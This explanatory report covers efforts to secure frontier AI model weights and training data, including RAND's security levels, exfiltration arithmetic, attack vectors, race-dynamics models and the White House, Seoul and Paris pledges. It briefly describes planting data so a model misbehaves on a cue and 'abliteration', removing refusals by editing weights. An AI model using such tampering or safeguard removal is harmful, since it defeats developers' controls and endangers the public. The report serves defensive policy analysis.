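# Political and industry agreement on securing AI model weights and training data

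## Model weights, training data and the security levels used to protect them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission or knowledge. Training data are the text, images, code, human feedback and other material the model learns from. AI companies, politicians in both main US parties, several governments and many AI safety advocates say that the weights of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) need protection from theft.

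It is harder to tell how much they agree on beyond that, because "protection" can mean keeping out a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service, and it can be promised by a company or required by law. People in this debate now share terms for describing how strong the protection is. Most of these terms come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that the American research organisation RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

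### Why the weights get most of the attention

Training a model means gradually adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The weights are stored in one or more files, which contain the result of all the developer's spending. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

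A rival who wants to rebuild such a model needs the chips, the data and the engineering methods, but a thief who has the file needs much less. According to RAND, the thief needs the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is how the weights are arranged. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and said the thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Running a big model no longer always takes a data centre. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model with 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, as one that can run on Apple desktop machines.

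The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever steals the weights can remove that safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

RAND also chose to focus on weights because they are easier to guard than the alternatives. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorise it. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, and few of the people who use a model need to read them directly. Developers never had exclusive control of much of their training data, because they scraped it from public sources or bought it from commercial aggregators. A developer can secure its own copy, and perhaps the human feedback it paid for, but the web pages remain public.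 RAND therefore left training data outside its scope, while acknowledging that their confidentiality matters.

### What file size does for the defender

The weights make a small package for what they contain, but a large one to move. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral published a model with one trillion parameters, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Suppose a company keeps a model of that size secret and stores each parameter in two bytes. That is a common format: a table in Mistral's *Model weights*, a page of its technical documentation, gives 250 gigabytes as the memory needed to run a model of 123 billion parameters, or about two bytes each. The arithmetic for the trillion-parameter model is then:

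- 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

An intruder who goes unnoticed for one night can copy everything out over an ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connection. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for the unauthorised copying of weights or data out of the systems that hold them.

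Stealing the weights would probably take less than 4.4 hours. RAND warns that models still perform decently when each parameter is stored in only 4 bits, which cuts the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer to 67 minutes. Many large models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for any given word, and RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. Transferring a quarter of the 4-bit copy over the same link would take about 17 minutes.

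Defenders can make theft slower by limiting how fast data leaves a server. One design RAND suggests is a server that accepts any code and data an authorised researcher uploads but releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the 2-terabyte file would take about 570 years to transfer out, and the 4-bit copy more than 140. RAND also suggests a looser limit of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher, with a ceiling of, for example, 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could transfer the 4-bit copy out in ten months. RAND advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

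At least one company has limited outbound traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its limits as "preliminary" in May 2025. It hopes to make transfer rates so low that an attacker who has already broken in would have great difficulty finishing copying the weights before someone notices.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limiting how much data can leave over the network. Some thought the limit would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously obstruct legitimate work. It wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, and RAND concedes that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

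### RAND's attackers and security levels

By 2024 several AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards, including security, to what a model can do. RAND observed that these policies had not yet specified concrete security measures, so outsiders could not judge what a promise of "strong security" meant. In response, RAND first sorted hacking and spying operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by staff, time, money and prior access. It then defined five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number.

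| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never laptops; outside security tests |
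| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Interfaces that resist copying; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

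SL3 is the first level to address insider threat, the risk that an employee or contractor steals, leaks or alters what they can reach. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It puts them in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, even though a lone researcher with a grudge has far less money and far better access than a gang. At SL3 RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network.

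To work out what each level needs, RAND catalogued 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone might reach the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising login credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- hard-won access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
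- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

Experts scored how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker. They judged eight routes probably infeasible for attackers in classes OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them. Strong defenses in one category do not make up for weak defenses in another. For example, excellent encryption does little to protect the weights if a forgotten second copy sits on a badly protected server.

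The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry task force that aims to give US companies the option of SL5 within three years. In 2025 she informally estimated that most of these companies were between SL2 and SL3.

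The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over details at SL3. On the top two levels, which matter most for defending against foreign governments, opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement suggests the five-point scale is less precise than it looks. RAND wrote that its benchmarks represent "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

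### Know-how is harder to lock up than a file

Thieves can also target the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are very valuable. According to the paper, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

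A thief who steals weights gets one working model immediately, while a thief who steals an insight can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to do so. The RAND team gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. An adversary who obtained this method before its inventors published it could have applied it to each new generation of models.

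A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages, slide decks and researchers' memories, and many staff need them to do their jobs. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an insight as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on outgoing data don't help, because an insight can fit in a few lines of code, which is less than even the 400-kilobyte allowance.

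Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights. Six are new, including shoulder surfing, former employees and coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no single person holds all of it. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker, and a company may reasonably aim for a higher level for its weights than for its insights. The upper levels would be hard on staff, since ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel and the measures for ISL5 include on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work.

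The report's definition of an insight includes new methods of cleaning data but excludes raw datasets, so neither RAND report sets security levels for training data.

### Theft, leaks, tampering, publication and distillation

People use "theft" loosely in this debate, and the remedies differ enough that it pays to keep several events apart.

Theft of model weights or training data means copying them without permission. The developer still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. In a leak, someone with legitimate access lets the material out, carelessly or deliberately, and it may then spread to anyone. The same act can be both, as when an employee secretly gives the weights to a competitor. Once strangers have copied a leaked file, getting it back is nearly impossible.

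Tampering means changing the weights or the training data. An attacker might, for example, plant material in the data that makes the finished model misbehave when given a certain cue. RAND's 2024 report covers copying but not tampering, so a high score on its scale does not directly show that a model is protected against sabotage. Thiergart argued that the incentive to sabotage grows as rivals catch up with each other, because a country with an equally good model has less reason to steal its rival's and more reason to damage it.

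A developer can deliberately publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Meta and Mistral both did this in October 2026. Guarding particular copies is pointless after publication, so any argument about security has to happen earlier, when the developer is deciding whether to publish.

Distillation is a routine technique in which one model is trained on the outputs of another and gains some of its abilities. Hugging Face (2026), a platform for sharing models, announced Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its own larger Muse model. The dispute is over distillation without permission, in which a competitor sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. RAND counts this among its 38 attack vectors. Guards and encrypted storage don't stop it, because the attacker never takes the weights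 and uses the same access as paying customers. The developer has to watch for suspicious patterns of queries instead, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards.

### Agreeing on an aim, a standard and compulsion

People can support "securing model weights" while committing to very little. There are three separate things to agree on, and people who agree on one may disagree on the others.

Agreement on the aim means accepting that the weights should be protected from theft, as when a company says "we take security seriously". This requires no action, and hardly anyone who builds closed models would disagree. Agreement on a standard means specifying how good the protection must be and against whom. An example is "we will meet SL3 before we release this model", which is a commitment a company can fail to meet. Acceptance of compulsion means accepting that a law, a regulator or a binding contract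 should require the company to protect the weights.

A legislature can require "reasonable" security without settling on a standard, and a company can voluntarily follow a demanding standard while lobbying against any law that would require it.

In this report, an enforced measure is a duty that someone outside the company can check and that carries a penalty if breached. A legal duty that nobody can check does not qualify, and neither does an independent audit with no consequences for failing it.

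In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put its new model, Claude Opus 4, under a security standard meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers, and said it was using more than 100 controls to meet it. By specifying the type of attacker, Anthropic went well beyond a statement of aim. But the company set the standard itself, chose to apply it, and reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model did not need them.

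## Why rival camps want weights secured, and the arguments against

Anthropic could defend its May 2025 security standard on the grounds that the model cost a lot to build, that a foreign government might want it, or that anyone who stole it could strip out its safeguards. Companies, national security writers and AI safety advocates tend to put different reasons first, but any one of these is enough to support securing the weights, so people who disagree about much else in AI policy share that aim. However, the reasons call for different amounts of security, and all of them face serious objections.

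### An asset, a lead and a set of safeguards

The simplest argument for securing weights is commercial. A competitor who copies them gets the product without paying to develop it. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, made the same point about distillation, arguing that Chinese laboratories that use it to extract an American model's abilities avoid the computing, engineering and safety costs of producing them.

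Stealing model weights becomes more tempting as training gets more expensive. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* soon after the company released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He expected training runs to soon cost more than Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which reportedly cost about $1 billion. At that point, even a theft that required an operation on the scale of Stuxnet would cost less than training the model.

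Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the national security case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" he argued that all of America's spending on AI is wasted if China can copy the finished model's weights. He thought the models of 2024 were worth little to a thief, but he feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research itself. Even if China were far behind, it could immediately use the stolen model to help build the next one, and the American lead would vanish. This feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, was a forecast in 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

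American officials and companies make much the same case. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance, and Anthropic has since quoted his warning. In a paper sketching two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI. In the better scenario, the US leads by 12 to 24 months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Weights may not be the first priority, however. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, said China's access to advanced chips and the tools to make them mattered most among the factors the US can control.

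Safety advocates worry that a stolen copy, free of its developer's controls, could reach a terrorist group. They also want developers to have time to stop and study a new model if they find something alarming in it, which is possible only if nobody else is about to run the same model without stopping. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, but one or two months would leave none. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Theft would shorten that time because the thief would not have to slow down.

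The safety and national security cases overlap. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* defends an American lead without assuming that China will use its models against the US. Chinese companies have lax safety standards and often publish their weights, so a lead gives the US time to prepare for anyone who might misuse such models. Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, doubts that the next few years are especially critical. If he is right, losing a year of that lead to theft matters less to everyone.

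These camps disagree about which attackers to defend against. A company worried about criminals and disloyal staff might stop at RAND's SL3. National security writers would find SL3 inadequate because they have China's intelligence services in mind. Safety advocates gain something at every level because each step up rules out some potential thieves, and a state that stole a dangerous model would have its own reasons to keep it from terrorists.

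### Whether better security makes a race worse

Some people who are very worried about AI are unsure whether securing weights helps at all, because security that stops rivals from stealing each other's models also makes it harder for them to tell how good those models are. Suppose two countries have equally good AI, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a disaster, each speeds up to be safe, sees the other speeding up, and speeds up again. Nuclear powers that can count each other's warheads have less reason to build more out of fear, and espionage may similarly give countries some idea of how advanced their rivals' AI is.

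Securing weights also gives both sides more reason to race, because it lets the winner keep its advantage. When the loser can copy the winner's weights, there is less difference between coming first and coming second.

The warhead comparison has an important flaw, though. Unlike counting a rival's warheads, stealing its model to see how good it is also gives you the model, which you can use to build a better one.

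In an example given by defenders of security, country X has a model that can automate about 90% of AI research. With its stock of chips, X needs about 4 months to build a much better model and another 4 to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. Its rival Y has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take Y 20 months using weights stolen from X. X would therefore win easily, reaching superintelligence in 8 months while Y would need 40.

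But neither side knows those figures. X thinks each of Y's steps could take anywhere from 5 to 80 months, and Y thinks each of X's could take from 1 to 16. So X plans for a rival who might finish in 5 months, which is sooner than X expects to finish even at full speed, and that leaves X no time for safety.

If Y can't steal the weights, it has to build a similar model itself, which would take 18 months (likely range 12 to 24). X can then plan on 12 + 5 = 17 months. The scenario treats speed as proportional to computing power, so X could spend half its chips on safety work, take 16 months instead of 8, and still finish in time. It would also have a year longer to negotiate with Y.

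The result depends heavily on how quickly Y can catch up without stealing. The last column of the table is 1 − (8 ÷ months available).

| How Y gets a comparable model | Months X can plan on | Computing power X can spend on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the weights | 5 | None |
| Builds it in 6 months | 11 | 27% |
| Builds it in 9 months | 14 | 43% |
| Builds it in 12 months | 17 | 53% |

The 6- and 9-month rows use AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The estimate appears in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The scenario's own range of 12 to 24 months is fairly optimistic, since it matches the lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 if US policy goes well. Security would protect a lead over another American company for even less time. Brundage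 thought no leading developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor.

The scenario also contains an error, because the 5 months covers only one of Y's two steps. Counting both would add about 5 months to every row, but X would still gain the same number of months from keeping its weights. A bigger weakness is that the arithmetic doesn't show that X would spend the time on safety, and a government that expects to win may just go faster.

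Another reply is that strong security is coming anyway, and having it ready early at least preserves the US lead over China. Suppose a company with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research, China steals it, and the US government responds by locking the company down. The two sides would then be close in capability and unable to see each other's progress, which on this view is about the worst combination for a race. Sceptics answer that the default is no real security against top states, even late in AI development, because keeping a widely used model from them would be unprecedented.

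### Seeing a rival's progress without stealing it

If the benefit of weak security is visibility, there may be better ways to get it. A company could let rivals use its best model over the internet without giving them the weights. The rivals would have to trust that this was the company's best model and that nobody had deliberately weakened it, but inspectors inside the company could check both.

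*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms with equally advanced technology do better by keeping pace with safety research when the risk from racing outweighs the extra profit growth. If each firm can hide its internal progress for a while, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer the delay, the bigger that lead can be and the harder restraint is to sustain.

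That supports the objectors' worry about secrecy, but transparency about capabilities could address it without handing over the weights. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which he called the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A rival still has to believe the evaluators, and they are extra people to vet.

More visibility isn't always better, either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model that varies how fast a firm learns that its rival has stopped and how confident it is that the rival is rational. When confidence is low, both firms race until disaster. When it is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection gets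 faster still.

The problem is worse between states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that China may keep up with an American superintelligence project if it can spy on the project, and may attack the project before it is finished if it can't. Monitoring an agreement is also risky, because inspectors may see military secrets along with what they came to check.

Katzke and Futerman still think restraint is achievable. In their illustrative game, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With a threshold that low, even mediocre verification would be enough, and they think rivals could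 easily spot the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need. But the conclusion depends on the points assigned. A government that valued sole possession of superintelligence at more than 10 would race whatever it believed about its rival.

### What security costs researchers

Strict security slows research. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute, and if a company limits who knows what, fewer people look at each problem. Brundage adds that some classic security measures won't work in AI. For example, American companies can't require every employee to have a security clearance, because too many of their essential staff are not US citizens.

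Strict security may hurt safety research more than other work. Much of safety research involves experimenting on the most capable model available, which requires broad access. Under the strictest rules, researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments and would have fewer colleagues to discuss them with. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often produces large amounts of data about the weights, and a limit on outgoing data might block it.

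In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner called AI companies' security problem a tragedy of the commons. A 10% slowdown from tighter security might hurt one company against its competitors, but if every company accepted it, the US would keep 90% of its speed as an advantage over China. Without security, he argued, it would keep 0%. He also expected the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thought companies would lose less research time by tightening security gradually than all at once in a crisis.

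The 0% figure describes the extreme case in which everything leaks immediately. But by the same calculation, a 10% slowdown is worthwhile if it stops more than 10% of the advantage from leaking. A 50% slowdown looks much harder to justify, and Brundage thinks no company could accept one.

To cut the cost, Brundage would apply the strictest measures only to the most important weights. He suspects that guarding a large share of algorithmic secrets, which leak easily, would be too expensive. Aschenbrenner thought those secrets were the more urgent problem and could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power to whoever had them. Both want much stronger security, but they disagree about what to guard first, and that choice largely determines how many researchers have to work under the restrictions.

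### Who ends up in control

Security can also concentrate power. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to selected critical infrastructure companies because of the model's hacking abilities. The Stimson Center commentary warned that such restrictions leave control of AI with a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable software. It recommended making computer systems more resilient and supporting open models. Katzke and Futerman worry that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, and that a secret project would give the public no say in how they used it.

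Guarding the weights and restricting the use of a model are separate decisions, however. A company can keep the file in a vault and sell access to millions of people. The Stimson Center's complaint is mostly about who may use a model, and a company could meet it without loosening its hold on the weights. (Those who want the weights published have a deeper disagreement.)

The objection is stronger against Aschenbrenner's plan. He thinks that keeping the weights from China would take something close to a government project, with security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and research done in sealed rooms. Merging several companies into one project would leave fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also create a more tempting target for spies, and Katzke and Futerman point out that a single attack could do more damage to a centralised project. A government could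 instead require high security at several competing companies, or provide it, which would preserve some competition, but nobody knows whether that security would stop a top intelligence service.

### Whether anyone can keep out the top states

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think nobody can protect AI from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. They have plenty of evidence, including Chinese hackers' theft of millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office and Stuxnet's infection of a heavily protected Iranian plant. Aschenbrenner reported one security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to secure them, if it made stealing them its first priority.

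Brundage replies that security sometimes works. Nuclear powers have kept their weapons out of terrorists' hands for decades while keeping them ready for use. Companies also routinely protect the cryptographic keys behind secure web traffic, some of which would be worth billions to a thief. Like RAND, Brundage relies on the weights file being large and on few people needing to handle it directly. He imagines a data centre where several people must approve any transfer of weights, and where equipment on each cable lets through only certain kinds of data. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than building one, which does not require perfect security.

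The comparisons to warheads and keys are imperfect. Unlike a stored warhead, a commercial model is in constant use. A large model also has to run across many chips, so it can't stay inside a special-purpose device as a key can. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, did not yet scale to production-size models when he wrote. He argues that the problem looks solvable and deserves investment, not that any company has solved it.

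### Why a company may skimp on security it favours

Company leaders who accept all of this and sincerely want strong security may still invest too little in it. As Brundage explains, security slows research and delays products now, while competitors are only months behind. Its benefits are uncertain and go largely to other people. If hackers steal a model and the public never finds out, users and national security may suffer without any consequences for the company.

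The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. A company that adopts strong security loses 3 points from delay, but it also makes a disastrous theft less likely, which adds 2 points for *each* of the two companies. Company A's result is listed first.

| | B adopts strong security | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts strong security** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

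If company B adopts strong security, company A gets 1 by adopting it too and 2 by not adopting it. If B doesn't adopt it, A gets −1 by adopting it alone and 0 by doing nothing. A does better without it in both cases, and so does B. So even if neither company is cynical, both go without it and get 0, though both would prefer to get 1 each by adopting it together.

A regulator could change this by fining any company without strong security 2 points, which would make adopting it the better choice whatever the other company does. Lowering the cost of security from 3 points to 1.5 would also work, because a company would then gain half a point even by acting alone. Brundage prefers making security cheaper, and proposes public money for confidential computing research, tax incentives for chip companies and shared open-source designs for giving staff access to models without exposing the weights.

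The table may be too pessimistic. If delay hurts mainly because customers go to a faster competitor, it hurts less when both companies are slow. If the loss from delay drops to 1 point each when both adopt strong security, each gets 3 and a company that backs out gets only 2, so neither wants to leave. A company would still lose by going first alone, but it would join if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do so. Remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, which Fudenberg and Koh quote, fit this version better. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". They were discussing AI development in general, but security poses the same problem.

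Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also thinks companies can raise each other's standards. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the latest example, which shows that companies do sometimes accept a delay alone. Companies can't easily compete on security, though, because job candidates can't see how well a company guards its servers. Amodei's essay also calls for legislation.

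If this account of incentives is right, companies should readily make voluntary pledges to protect their weights, and be most specific about the cheaper levels of protection, against criminals and ordinary insiders. Their promises about the most capable state attackers should be vaguer, set further in the future, or conditional on what competitors and governments do. Companies should also favor shared research, and rules that bind their rivals too, over going first. It would be good evidence against the account if a company, with no law requiring it, paid for state-proof security years before its competitors and let outsiders check it.

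## What companies and governments have pledged

Since 2023, AI companies have signed three main joint pledges on frontier AI. The White House arranged the first, and the other two came out of meetings in Seoul and Paris. Several leading developers have also published their own frontier safety frameworks. The incentives just described should lead companies to make firm promises about defending against criminals and ordinary insiders, and looser ones about defending against states. The company frameworks mostly fit this prediction. The joint pledges are too general to test it because none specifies a type of attacker.

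### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The third commitment covers protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

To find out whether companies kept their word, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of them are about weights:

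- cybersecurity practices that protect the weights
- a programme for detecting insider threats
- access to the weights only for staff who need it

None of the 30 is about protecting training data from theft.

The companies also promised to treat the weights as core intellectual property and to guard them like their most valuable trade secrets. This is the closest the commitments come to a standard, but it allows a company that is careless with its trade secrets to be equally careless with its weights. Companies usually protect trade secrets against competitors and departing employees, so the promise fits the commercial case for security better than the national security case.

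In July 2023, the promise to protect model weights covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, this excluded GPT-4 itself and any company's next model that merely matched it. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signer's own best one. This made the promise meaningful for companies well behind the leaders, but it still excluded every model they already had.

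The commitment covers only "unreleased" weights, so Meta did not break it by publishing the weights of its Llama 2 model in the same week that it signed.

The companies said they would start following the commitments immediately and continue until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept them, and that only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything.

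### Seoul adds a deadline, but only for paperwork

The British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and more had joined by February 2025. The group was much more international than the one that signed the White House's commitments. It included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Elon Musk's xAI also signed.

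The signers reused the White House language on weights almost word for word. They agreed "to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased weights, according to ETO AGORA's copy of the commitments. The commitments list this among the "current best practices" that the companies said they would implement, but do not describe what the best practice is.

More significantly, all 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That summit took place in France in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and describe how the company would stay below them. One example the commitments give is securing unreleased model weights. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if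 they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.

Together, these promises would require a company to stop if it built a dangerous model and couldn't protect its weights well enough. But each company writes its own framework and decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. It may also change its approach later if it publishes the change and its reasons. The companies had a deadline for describing their security plans but none for reaching any particular level of security.

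### The Paris Call drops the subject

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

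The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is still open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

The missing signatories matter more than these discrepancies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. xAI is on neither list. The governments of the two leading AI countries are therefore missing, as are three of the five American developers whose frameworks appear below.

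The declaration contains no promise to protect weights from theft and no mention of protecting training data. Its signers refer to the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so they haven't disowned the earlier promise. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", removing a model's learned refusals by editing its weights, and say that any response should preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs all publish weights, and they might have found it harder to sign a text about restricting access to weights.

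The Paris signers went further than those in Seoul in one respect, committing to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under their oversight and with independent evaluation. This comes close to accepting mandatory rules. But it adds no requirement to protect model weights in countries whose authorities have no standard for doing so, and the US government, which has authority over the main American signers, did not join.

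The other promises would do little to reveal weak security:

- Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". An evaluator who tests how a model behaves learns little about who can copy the file.
- Signers see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, which could include a theft of weights. They promise only to explore whether a mechanism for this would help.

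The published versions also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the areas that need urgent results. The Canadian text omits verification. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, which seems fair with regard to model weights.

| Pledge | Weights | Theft of training data | Standard | Deadline | Outside check on security |
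|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Yes, if unreleased | No | As for the company's best trade secrets | None; effective immediately | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, if unreleased | No | "Current best practices" | February 2025, for publishing a framework | None |
| Paris, 2026 | No | No | None for weights | None | None; outside evaluation is of models |

A week later, governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, and this time the United States joined. The other signers were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technology. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) presents it as an agreement about supply chains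 and economic security. Copying a model's weights is clearly an unauthorised transfer, but so is smuggling chips, and a government can want to stop smuggling without having a view on how a company should guard its servers.

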